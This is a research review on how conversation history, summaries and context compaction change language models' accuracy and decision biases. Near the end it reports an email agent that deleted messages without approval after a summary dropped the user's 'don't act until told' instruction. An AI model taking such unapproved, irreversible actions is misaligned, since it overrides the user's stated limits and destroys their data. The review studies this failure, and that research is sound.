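Conversation can also make a task harder even when the earlier replies contain no mistakes. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models 800 travel problems, such as adding up ticket prices or finding the shortest walk between several sights. Each problem appeared both by itself and as the last question in a conversation with a travel assistant, with the same data. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems and substantially lower in conversation.

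In one example, the model was asked which train was the last to arrive before sunset, which was at 7:57pm. When the question was isolated from the conversation, the model correctly chose the train departing at 5:59pm. In the conversation, it recommended a train that arrived at 9:27pm, "before sunset", and gave the time of sunset as 9:20pm.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Merging the user's requests into a single message raised scores, and spreading the isolated problem over several turns lowered them. These results don't support the second view, because the tested models hadn't written the earlier assistant turns and so had no errors of their own to copy. Those turns came from templates, which a language model had paraphrased and the researchers had checked.

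When a model does badly on a task split across turns, some of the loss may come from the conversational format, regardless of what the model said earlier. In dialogue, models wrote much shorter replies and tended to answer before justifying the answer. Instructions to act as an assistant lowered the scores of about half the models even without a conversation.

### Real conversations

Split tasks are artificial, and real users change the subject. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.2 on 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges from two public collections. From the second turn onwards, each model answered the user's message with the full history and with several reduced histories. Another model, GPT-5, then compared each reduced-history reply with the full-history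 reply, once for quality and once for staying on topic.

| What the model read before the new message | Models that did at least as well as with the full history: quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
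| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"At least as well" is generous here because it includes small losses, with up to ten percentage points between the two confidence intervals. But one-sentence summaries often did better than the full replies, and the reduced histories used about an eighth of the context. These summaries are safer than a running summary of the whole conversation because they shorten only the assistant's replies and leave every user message in its original wording.

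In one example, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map. Three turns later, the user asked for t-SNE, another method with the same purpose. With the earlier code in its context, the model copied that code's distance measure, Jaccard, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier code, it wrote a correct version.

In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked GPT-5.2's replies for such carry-over and flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). Most often, in 39 cases, GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier reply's assumptions or task despite new instructions from the user. In another 30 cases it reused unsuitable code, and in 27 it repeated a false fact. In these errors the model favoured what it had already read, as the second view predicts.

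Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies in the 96 cases of these three kinds with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or random code. GPT-5.2 answered again, and Claude Haiku detected no carry-over in any of the cases. The researchers conclude that the content of the replies, not the length of the context, causes the problem.

The result of 96 out of 96 is less impressive than it sounds. The model can't copy old code if that code is gone, so carry-over had to disappear almost by definition. The test doesn't show whether the new replies were good. It also didn't include a second attempt with the original replies in place, where some of the flagged errors might have vanished anyway.

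The main comparison has two limits. In 36.4% of cases, the user's later message was a new request that needed no history, so a reduced context could hardly hurt. The old replies also came from the model in the original conversation, typically a version of GPT-4, rather than the model under test. When the researchers repeated the test with each model's own replies, leaving them out improved results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. This study is the most critical of keeping old replies, but Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, its strongest model, still gave better answers with them.

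Nearly all of these results also depend on GPT-5's judgments of quality. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed on quality in 74, which is reassuring, but the sample was small and the checker was not independent. New replies were about 25% shorter with summaries, so any preference the judge had for short or long answers could have shifted the results. The judge also saw the full history, which might have influenced its verdicts. When it saw only the user's messages, though, the results if anything favored leaving the replies out more.

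### The same user messages, with and without replies

Şenol used tasks with exact answers, so he did not need a judge. His first study took 48 of the split maths problems, with 4 to 9 messages each, and compared the full history with a version that kept only the user's messages. At every turn, the model had to give either a final answer or a notice that it needed more information. He planned the whole analysis before collecting any data.

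| Model | Solved with its own replies | Solved with user messages only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 (0.688) | 43 of 48 (0.896) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 (0.854) | 46 of 48 (0.958) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 (0.063) | 17 of 48 (0.354) |

All three models did better without their earlier replies. The differences for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B are too large to plausibly be chance, but Llama-4 Scout's could be. Across the three models, there were 34 cases where a model succeeded at a task only without its earlier replies, and 5 where it succeeded only with them.

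With its own replies in the context, Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn, even though it already had everything. This failure was unexpected and is the opposite of a premature answer, but it still fits the broader idea that models repeat what they did before. They seem to repeat whatever their earlier replies contain, whether that is a premature commitment or a request for more information.

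These conversations are so short that length is an unlikely cause of the difference, but Şenol had no length-matched control to exclude it.

### Replacing every reply with one word

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Li and colleagues who measured position bias, ran that control in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. Their study separates length from content more cleanly than any other so far. They used the six families of split tasks with five models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-14B and the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when a task came in pieces, with losses ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1. The problem therefore also affects models newer than the ones in which researchers first described it.

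The researchers took a finished conversation, kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. Any change in the score then comes from the missing replies, apart from random variation. In a second version, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply.

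| Replies replaced in | Replacement | Change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,973 conversations | One word | +0.027 | 0.013 to 0.041 |
| Function calls only | One word | +0.223 | 0.181 to 0.265 |
| Programs only | One word | −0.133 | −0.180 to −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 only | One word | −0.149 | −0.186 to −0.111 |
| 264 conversations | One word | +0.069 | 0.024 to 0.115 |
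| The same 264 | Same length as the original | +0.068 | 0.027 to 0.110 |

The last two rows show that restoring the original length took away almost none of the benefit, so the gain came from removing the content of the replies. This is the opposite of the masked-filler result, where length did harm even though there was no content to mislead the model.

The control isn't precise enough to rule out length entirely. The difference between the two versions was −0.001, but its confidence interval runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so shortening the text could still account for more than half of the 0.069 gain. The researchers also matched the number of words rather than tokens, and hundreds of repetitions of "Acknowledged" are unusual input for a model. With 264 conversations, one can conclude at most that length isn't needed to explain the result.

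The small average effect is a bigger problem for the second view. Across the five models, splitting the tasks lowered scores by an average of 0.186, and replacing the models' own replies recovered 0.027, about a seventh of the drop. If those replies were the main cause of the drop, replacing all of them should have recovered much more.

The results also varied widely across models and task families. Four of the five models gained, by about 0.07 on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost twice that much. The whole average gain comes from function calls. If each task family counts equally, the other five average about −0.01.

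Models may fail the function-call tasks because they don't repeat calls they have already written, rather than because those calls mislead them. In one task, the user wants a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 of Maroon 5, and names each artist in a separate message. Li and colleagues scored only the final reply. A model that had already written the Taylor Swift call might sensibly write only the Maroon 5 call at the end, and the scoring program would mark it wrong. If its earlier call were replaced by "Acknowledged", it would write both. This is a guess, but reading the failed replies would show whether it is right.

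The effect may be the opposite when the model writes programs, because replacing an earlier draft with one word removes work that the model could reuse. Among all conversations scored only as success or failure, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Old replies evidently help in some conversations and hurt in others, and the average effect is small because these two large effects partly cancel.

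Li and colleagues' results for maths are harder to reconcile with Şenol's. They report only small effects, whereas GPT-4o-mini solved 10 more of Şenol's 48 problems when he removed its replies. The studies tested different models, which may fully explain the difference, but they also handled the replies differently. Removing them, as Şenol did, leaves something close to a single list of facts, while Li and colleagues replaced each one with "Acknowledged", which keeps the alternation of user and assistant. Huang and colleagues also replaced each reply with a placeholder, and recovered only part of the loss on the same set of maths problems. Kartáč and colleagues found that merging the turns raises scores. Together, these findings suggest that the form of a dialogue causes part of the harm that people attribute to its content.

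### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also looked for the replies that made later performance worse. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had failed, or scored clearly lower, on a task that it handled well when given it in a single message. In each conversation, they replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", had the model write all its later replies again, and scored the result. They then restored that reply and repeated the process with the next one, producing 1,440 usable versions.

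At least one replacement improved the score in 151 of the 237 conversations, or 63.7%. In tasks that can only succeed or fail, 48.4% of the failures became successes with at least one of the replacements. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of the replacements helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made the result worse. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relationship to whether replacing it helped, so deleting the oldest replies first wouldn't reliably remove the harmful ones.

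It is easy to read too much into the 63.7% figure. All these conversations had gone badly, so many could only improve, and each got about six chances to do so. If replacing a reply had no effect, but rerunning the rest of the conversation turned a failure into a success 10% of the time, six independent attempts would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations, close to the study's 48.4%.

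A 10% chance is plausible, because outputs varied even though the researchers had set the models to avoid random choices where possible. When they repeated 60 of the replacements that had made the largest difference, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Laban and colleagues found similar instability with the same setting, where good and bad runs of GPT-4o on split tasks differed by about 30 points.

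Li and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to rerun the same conversations unchanged and count how many recover. Two thirds of the conversations that improved did so after several different replacements, which is more than a uniform 10% chance would produce. But some conversations may succeed on some runs and fail on others, and those would improve repeatedly whatever the researchers replaced. Without the control, we don't know what share of failures a single bad reply caused. The average gain of 0.027 doesn't have this weakness, because it includes the conversations that went well.

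These conversations were also short. Each reply could have at most 1,000 tokens, and the selected conversations had about six replies before the last one, so a typical history held no more than 6,000 tokens of the model's own writing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about contexts of 30,000 tokens, the length at which Du and colleagues measured their largest losses. A model could easily follow its own bad replies in a short conversation and have trouble with length itself in a long one. The smaller models that Sinha and colleagues tested had both problems in the same task.

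## Third view: the bias is in how the model decides, whatever the context

If a model makes bad choices because of how it weighs its options, it should make them even when the prompt is only a few sentences long. Replacing the history with a summary would then not prevent them, because the model would still weigh its options the same way.

Finding a bias in a short prompt doesn't show how much a long one adds, though. Suppose a model should keep the default option half the time, but keeps it 70% of the time in a short prompt and 85% after a long conversation. Then 20 percentage points of the bias come from how the model decides and 15 from the conversation, so replacing the conversation with a summary could remove at most 15. To measure both parts, researchers need to give the model the same choice at several prompt lengths, which few have done.

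### A default option in a short prompt

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current one. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested for it with three classic problems. In one, a professor chooses between a prestigious college and a less prestigious one that offers a better chance of tenure. The professor already works at the first college in some versions, at the second in others, and at neither in the rest. The colleges stay the same, so any systematic difference in the choices comes from which college, if either, is the current one.

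GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini still gave biased answers when they saw only the choice problem, with no earlier dialogue and no instruction to act like a person. For this condition, Pilli and Nallur report how closely the bias matched that of human participants, but not its raw size. Their figures therefore can't be used as a baseline to subtract from the bias in a longer prompt.

They do give raw sizes for two kinds of earlier dialogue. In these runs the prompt told the model that it was a participant in a study and gave it a real participant's details. In the simple dialogue, a chatbot asked yes-or-no questions, for example about music. In the complex one, the chatbot described artists whose fees and ratings depended on one another, and asked for comparisons. The table gives the bias as Cohen's *h*, which runs from 0 for no effect to 3.14 for a complete reversal of choices.

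| Choice problem | GPT-4.1, simple dialogue | GPT-4.1, complex dialogue | People, simple | People, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Investment | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| College jobs | 2.78 | 2.77 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

An *h* of 1.50 is equivalent to choosing an option 84% of the time when it is the default and 16% of the time when the other option is. An *h* of 0.89 is equivalent to about 72% and 28%. The harder dialogue therefore weakened GPT-4.1's bias on the budget problem without removing it. On the college problem, the bias was already so close to the maximum that it could hardly have grown.

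The direction of this effect is not settled. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), a companion study by the same researchers with six problems, found that complex dialogue strengthened some biases in people and that models reproduced this pattern. Both studies compare an easy conversation with a harder one, but neither uses long conversations.

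These problems are also famous, so a model may be repeating what it has read about them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Asch's conformity experiment, in which the other participants all give an obviously wrong answer. The open model gpt-oss-120B followed them in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, and in none when it described a routine group task. A few words of context were enough to produce this bias, which doesn't fit the view that it is the same in every context.

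### Two products in two browser tabs

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested agents on shopping, a less familiar task than a textbook problem. The agents had to compare two products in an online shop and put the better one in the cart. The study ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. Each trial lasted at most ten actions, and the reported totals work out to about 6,000 tokens per request.

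Some trials added a line to one product's page saying, for example, that the product was a best seller or a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. The researchers call these lines nudges. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices | Viewed first, equal ratings and prices |
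|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 92.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

Preferring a cheaper or better-rated product is reasonable when the user has stated no preference, though Cherep and colleagues call all of these effects biases. Even a nudge may carry some information, but the order of the pages carries none, so the last column is the clearest evidence of bias. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always took the first product it saw, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned heavily towards the second. With ratings matched, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect.

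The nudges lost most of their effect when the prompt added that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations. A sentence like that in a summary would act as advice, however long the summary was. The study didn't vary the length of the history.

### One hundred choices and two records of them

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave models a history that grew with each choice. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose between two options 100 times and saw the payoffs of both options after each choice. The models therefore didn't need to explore and could have compared the options' average payoffs.

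The models mostly followed the latest result instead. Averaged over four tasks, 78% to 91% of their choices matched the option that had paid more in the previous round, compared with 67% for people. In one task, option A always paid nothing, while option B paid 1 in 90% of rounds and lost 10 in the rest. B loses 0.1 per round on average, but it beats A in most rounds, and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time. This fault differs from the early commitment that JafariRaviz and colleagues found in search tasks, because a model that follows the latest result will switch as soon as another option does better.

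Horowitz and Plonsky compared two ways of presenting the history. In the chat version, the past rounds were ordinary turns of the conversation. In the other, every new prompt listed all the past rounds, with the model's choice, its payoff and the payoff the alternative would have given.

The difference was largest in a task where the better option never paid less than the other. Gemini chose the better option 67% of the time in the chat version and 96% with the list. GPT-4o mini chose it 59% of the time in the chat version and 77% with the list. The options differed by 1 point per round on average, so the list cut expected regret over 100 rounds from 33 points to 4 for Gemini and from 41 to 23 for GPT-4o mini.

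The list led to better choices in six of eight comparisons across the two models and four tasks. The exceptions were GPT-4o mini's results in the two tasks with rare, large payoffs, where it did worse with the list. Both versions covered every past round, so the gains can't come from leaving out old rounds. A summary might also help by laying out the facts more clearly. But the list didn't remove the bias, as both models still picked the previous round's winner more than 80% of the time.

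The quality of the models' choices mostly didn't change over the 100 rounds. The main exception was Gemini with the list, which improved in two tasks. If the growing history had been the main problem, later choices should have been worse. This is only weak evidence against a length effect, because the models also had more information about the payoffs in later rounds, which could have offset some of the harm.

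### More money for a failing division

Repeating an early choice in a long conversation resembles what psychologists call escalation of commitment, in which people keep investing in a failing project because they have already invested in it. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this with a classic investment task. The model played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of two divisions. It was then told how that division had performed over five years, and split another $20 million between the two.

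People invest most in a failing division when they chose it themselves, but o4-mini invested least in that case. It gave an average of $4.65 million to a failing division it had chosen and $5.18 million to one chosen by a predecessor. Successful divisions got more than $14 million in both cases. When the model instead advised a vice-president who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, it supported none of 500 such plans.

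Two other setups produced escalation. In one, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. They kept funding the failing division in 99.2% of cases when they were equals, and in 46.2% when one was a vice-president and the other an assistant. Both groups could exchange the same number of messages, so the difference is more likely due to their roles than to the length of the discussion. The figures need checking, though, because the paper also gives 0.462 and 0.992 as the two groups' average share of money for one division, the same digits as the escalation rates. It gives the overall average as 0.487, which is impossible for groups of nearly equal size.

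The other setup used a single prompt. The model played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for over two decades, owned stock options tied to it, and faced a divorce and a child's tuition fees. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 1,949 of 2,000 trials. In these trials, the model had made no earlier choice of its own to stay committed to. But no version of the prompt left out the personal details, and the stock options arguably gave the character a good reason to fund the division.

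Other models show little sign of a general tendency to escalate. Bose found no such effect in gpt-oss-120B with either the textbook story or an invented one, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. In all 2,000 trials reported in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev refused to invest. But the probability it assigned to investing rose from 1.00% to between 5.92% and 7.12% when the original story mentioned earlier spending, so a bias can exist without changing any decision. A longer history might strengthen the bias enough to change some decisions, but the experiment didn't test this.

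### Bets after a loss

Gambling is a clearer case of models choosing badly with almost no history. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 and a simulated slot machine that won 30% of the time and paid three times the bet. Each bet loses 10% on average, so the best decision is to stop at once. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model could choose any amount from $5 to $100.

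Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose how much to bet. Bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and from 5% to 72% with free ones. After a single loss, the bet as a share of the remaining money rose by an average of 58% in the free games. Part of that increase is automatic, because a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11.1% of the $90 left after a loss. The share rose by 10% in the fixed games, where nothing else could raise it.

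To find out which freedom mattered, the researchers added one at a time for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The bet is always $70 | 2.0% |
| The model picks one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5.0% |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85.0% |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80.0% |

The jump comes when the model can change its bet after a loss. In a related investment game, asking the models to set their own target also raised bankruptcies, from about 19% to about 36%, and they often raised the target during play. Copying from the prompt seems to explain little of this, because when Lee and colleagues added an example game with rising bets, bankruptcies increased in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule.

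Every prompt listed all the earlier rounds of the game, and the example prompt in the paper also counts the current run of losses. The researchers varied the betting rules and the instructions, but not how much of this history the model saw. Llama bet a growing share of its money as a game went on, but the history got longer as the money ran out, so their effects can't be separated.

Gemini 2.5 Flash provides the clearest evidence that a model can go bankrupt without a history. It went bankrupt in 769 of its 1,600 free-betting games, and in 320 of those it lost everything on its first bet. A summary could not have prevented those 320 losses, because there were no earlier bets to summarize.

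### The same task with more history

A few studies did change the amount of history. Chauhan and Venkateswarlu (2026), in *Less is More*, gave four models the last 5, 10, 15, 25 or 50 purchases of each of 50 shoppers and asked them to predict what the shopper would buy next. The average prompt grew from 288 tokens to 2,371, but the average quality score only fell from 0.19 to 0.18 out of 1. No model's score changed significantly between 5 purchases and 50.

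Cutting nine tenths of the history neither helped nor hurt, which is what the third view predicts, but the result supports that view only weakly. The scores were low throughout, and the measure was crude. It combined keyword overlap between the predicted and actual products with a category check, so a sensible suggestion could score badly if the shopper didn't happen to buy it. The older purchases may also have added useful information and distraction in roughly equal amounts. And 2,371 tokens is a short text, so the result can't rule out harm at 30,000 tokens.

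Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, separated the effect of a history's length from the effect of its content. Their agents had to follow a chain of four documents to an answer. Some started with no history, some with ten search steps along a dead end, and some with ten neutral steps, recorded at within 5% of the dead-end record's length. The researchers then checked whether each agent reached the productive documents at least once in 12 further actions.

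Qwen3-Next did so in 100% of trials without a history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Length accounts for 13 points of this drop, and the content of the history accounts for the other 63.5. The neutral history made no difference in the other eight models. The dead-end history lowered the rate by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven of them and had no effect on MiniMax M2.5.

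These results count against the third view for this kind of persistence, because the agents had trouble finding the productive documents only when a failed search filled their context. The results also support only part of the second view, because whether the prompt described the failed work as the agent's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference.

The same study found a bias that a single extra sentence can trigger. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Biases in short prompts therefore persist in some 2026 models, but not in all of them.

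Xiao and Yu's test could easily have missed a small effect of length. With the neutral history, eight of the nine models found the productive documents in every trial, so the task was too easy to reveal a slight decline. The history was also only ten search steps long, with three short results per step, which is much less than an agent accumulates in a day's work.

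## Fourth view: the full history helps, and compression damages decisions

A long record shows what the model has tried, what happened and what the user asked for, though it also contains dead ends and outdated facts. If models use this record well, their decisions should improve as they read more of it and get worse when a summary replaces it. It is fairly easy to show that the information helps, but much harder to show that a model needs the original transcript rather than a good summary.

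### A research log and a list of past answers

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, built a system that runs machine-learning experiments in rounds. After each round, a language model called the controller decides whether to start a new line of work, extend the best solution so far, refine it or stop. They tested the system on two tasks, with a budget of ten rounds each, and varied how much of the history the controller read.

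| What the controller read | Forecasting error (lower is better) | Image classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.4299 | 83.71 |
| The last round | 0.4244 | 84.01 |
| The full log and the best solution | 0.4172 | 84.63 |

Results improved at each step on both tasks. In the forecasting task, the controller without a history reached its best result in round 4, did not improve in the remaining six rounds, and repeated some directions. With the full log, it first beat the baseline in round 4 and then improved on that solution in each of the next three rounds.

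The differences are small, though, and seem to come from one run per setting. The controller without a history also had to restart from the baseline every round, so it lost its best program as well as its memory. The "full history" was already a compact text, with one line per round, details of only the last five rounds, a short description of the best solution, and lessons restricted to measured facts. That is closer to a good running summary than to a transcript, so the study is evidence that losing the history hurts, but not that summarizing it does.

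A record of past answers can also correct a bias. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in one conversation where the model could see its earlier answers. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but chose every digit about equally often in a single conversation.

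The B-score of an answer $a$ is the difference between the two rates:

$$B(a) = P_{\text{separate}}(a) - P_{\text{single}}(a).$$

For GPT-4o and the digit 7, the difference is roughly 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. On questions that asked for a random choice, the share of GPT-4o's top answer fell from 0.77 to 0.29 when it could see its past answers. The share fell from 0.89 to 0.68 on questions of opinion and from 0.68 to 0.39 on hard factual questions. Some preferences didn't change. When asked to vote for Trump or Biden in an imaginary 2024 election, GPT-4o chose Biden every time, with or without its past answers.

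This is the opposite of what happens when a model copies its earlier replies. The record probably helps with this particular task because a model can only avoid overusing 7 if it knows how often it has picked that number. Repeating the question may also suggest to the model that the user wants a different answer. On hard questions, varying the answers stops the model from repeating the same error but doesn't make it more accurate. A short tally of past answers might work as well as the full conversation, but Vo and colleagues did not test this.

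### The same decision with three versions of the past

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a summary directly with the original record. The agent worked in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps that an agent operates through commands. It could look up information again after that information dropped out of its context. The model MiniMax-M3 acted as the agent and wrote the summaries. Whenever the context exceeded its budget, a new summary replaced it, and each summary built on the one before.

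The researchers took runs that included at least one summary and went back to the last decision before the agent finished. They kept the task and the state of the apps the same, gave the model three versions of the past, and sampled ten next actions from each. These are the results with a budget of 2,000 tokens:

| What the model read | Finished the task | Finished in the required form |
|---|---|---|
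| A summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| The newest turns, with the oldest deleted | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| The full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |

With the summary, the agent more often kept acting after the work was done or added content nobody had asked for. It also finished less often with summaries at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. If anything, the choice of moment favours the summary, since the agent had actually finished at that moment while reading a summary.

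However, the fourth view doesn't predict that deleting the oldest turns would beat the full history. But the test covers only moments when finishing was probably right, so a context that makes the agent finish too readily would also score well, and deletion may have had this effect. With the same 2,000-token budget, the agent solved 42.2% of whole tasks with deletion and 72.8% with summaries. With budgets of 4,000 tokens or more, deletion did as well as summaries or slightly better, and both did worse than the full history.

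A second experiment measured how much a summary changes the agent's choices in general. It used total-variation distance, which compares two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, over the possible next actions $a$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the action probabilities are identical and 1 if the two contexts lead to no actions in common. Suppose that with the full history an agent opens the inbox 60% of the time and finishes 40% of the time, and with a summary it does the reverse. Each probability changes by 0.2, so the distance is half the total change of 0.4, or 0.2. Min and colleagues sampled 24 actions from each context. Two samples of that size from the same 50–50 choice would differ by about 0.12 on average, so the researchers corrected the distances for chance.

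They then varied only the newest turns, meaning those since the previous summary, and measured the distance from the agent's choices with the full history:

- 0.149 when the newest turns followed the previous summary word for word
- 0.233 when an updated summary covered them
- 0.289 when the model read only the previous summary and the newest turns were missing

The distance of 0.149 comes from the older turns, which the model still read only in summary. Leaving out the newest turns added 0.140 to that distance, and summarizing them added 0.084. The updated summary therefore lost about 60% of the newest turns' effect on the agent's choices. This figure is rough because such distances are not necessarily additive.

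A summary can change a model's choices without making them worse, since the full history may have been misleading it. To find out whether the changes did harm, Min and colleagues restored the apps to their state at 590 points where a summary had replaced the text, then let the agent continue for up to five actions with and without the new summary. At least some of the changes were harmful. With the summary, about 11 more of every 100 first actions failed or were blocked, and the agent repeated more of its earlier commands, especially from the second action onwards.

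### Plain summaries and better ones

The damage depended heavily on the instructions for writing the summary. Min and colleagues showed a model pairs of summaries written at the same point and had it use them to improve the instructions. They counted a summary as better if it led to fewer blocked or repeated actions. They then tested the new instructions on 168 other AppWorld tasks, with a budget of 4,096 tokens. The usual instructions came from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant.

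| What the agent read | MiniMax-M3: tasks solved (%) | Kimi-K2.7-Code: tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| The newest turns, with the oldest deleted | 63.7 | 58.3 |
| Summary with OpenClaw's instructions | 71.4 | 46.1 |
| Summary with improved instructions | 77.1 | 84.5 |

For Kimi, better instructions removed the whole 36.6-point loss. Kimi even did slightly better than with its full history, but with two runs per task, that difference could easily be chance. MiniMax-M3's solve rate was still 8.6 points lower than with its full history, even though the researchers had developed the instructions on that model. The results support a narrower version of the fourth view, in which ordinary summaries do a lot of damage and good ones do little or none, depending on the model.

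Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, found a similar difference in short conversations, including the split tasks that Laban and colleagues designed. A plain summarizer lowered success and often left out the user's instructions, whereas their system mostly matched or improved on the scores with the full history. Their system condenses four turns at a time. It gives the summarizer worked examples of what to shorten, drop and keep word for word, and uses a simple rule to leave some information-rich conversations uncondensed.

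The evidence for an improvement is weak. The score on function calls rose from 81.1% to 86.8%. But the score on database queries also rose, by 2.5 points, even though the average history shrank only from 105 tokens to 104, so a gain of that size can arise by chance. The difference across all ten sets of tasks was not statistically significant.

The losses without the protective rule are clearer. When the system condensed every conversation, scores fell from 0.18 to 0.09 for table captions and from 0.13 to 0.08 for document summaries, so part of the system's success came from leaving some conversations uncondensed.

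Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, compared ways of compressing an agent's history in nearly 35,000 runs with three open models. On 100 bugs from real software projects, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 53.0% with the full history and 42.0% with a plain summary. The model fixed 53.7% when the software only replaced old tool outputs with a placeholder. A plain summary lowered the fix rate by 12.7 points for GLM-4.7-Flash and by 3.0 points for Devstral-Small-2.

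All three models fixed more bugs when a structured summary covered only the older part of the history and left recent turns untouched. The gain was 6.7 to 8.7 points. This fits the AppWorld finding that the newest turns lose much of their effect when a summary replaces them.

### Instructions that disappear from summaries

A summary can keep an agent working towards its goal but omit the limits the user set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built the research controller, call these limits side constraints in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

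In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the constraint. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the constraint (37%).

Losing the constraint may not be the only problem, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the constraint right after the summary. In one session without the reminder, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, and a reminder might not fully undo such a change. But the period before the summary is not a fair comparison, because nobody had yet told the agent to continue. The agent might have deleted emails in some of those 13 sessions even with the full history.

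In a broader test, Wang and colleagues hid a single constraint in long histories. The compression methods kept it only 17% of the time on average. The test was hard because the constraint appeared only in the first message and many of the histories strung together separate conversations on similar topics. Methods that did well with 10,000 tokens did much worse with 100,000. To fix this, the researchers had a small model copy constraints from the user's messages into a separate list, which they attached to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints.

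Losses in real coding sessions are smaller, but some kinds of instruction are lost far more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 sessions containing 269 user constraints and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a lost requirement from its unfinished program, but not which files it must not touch.

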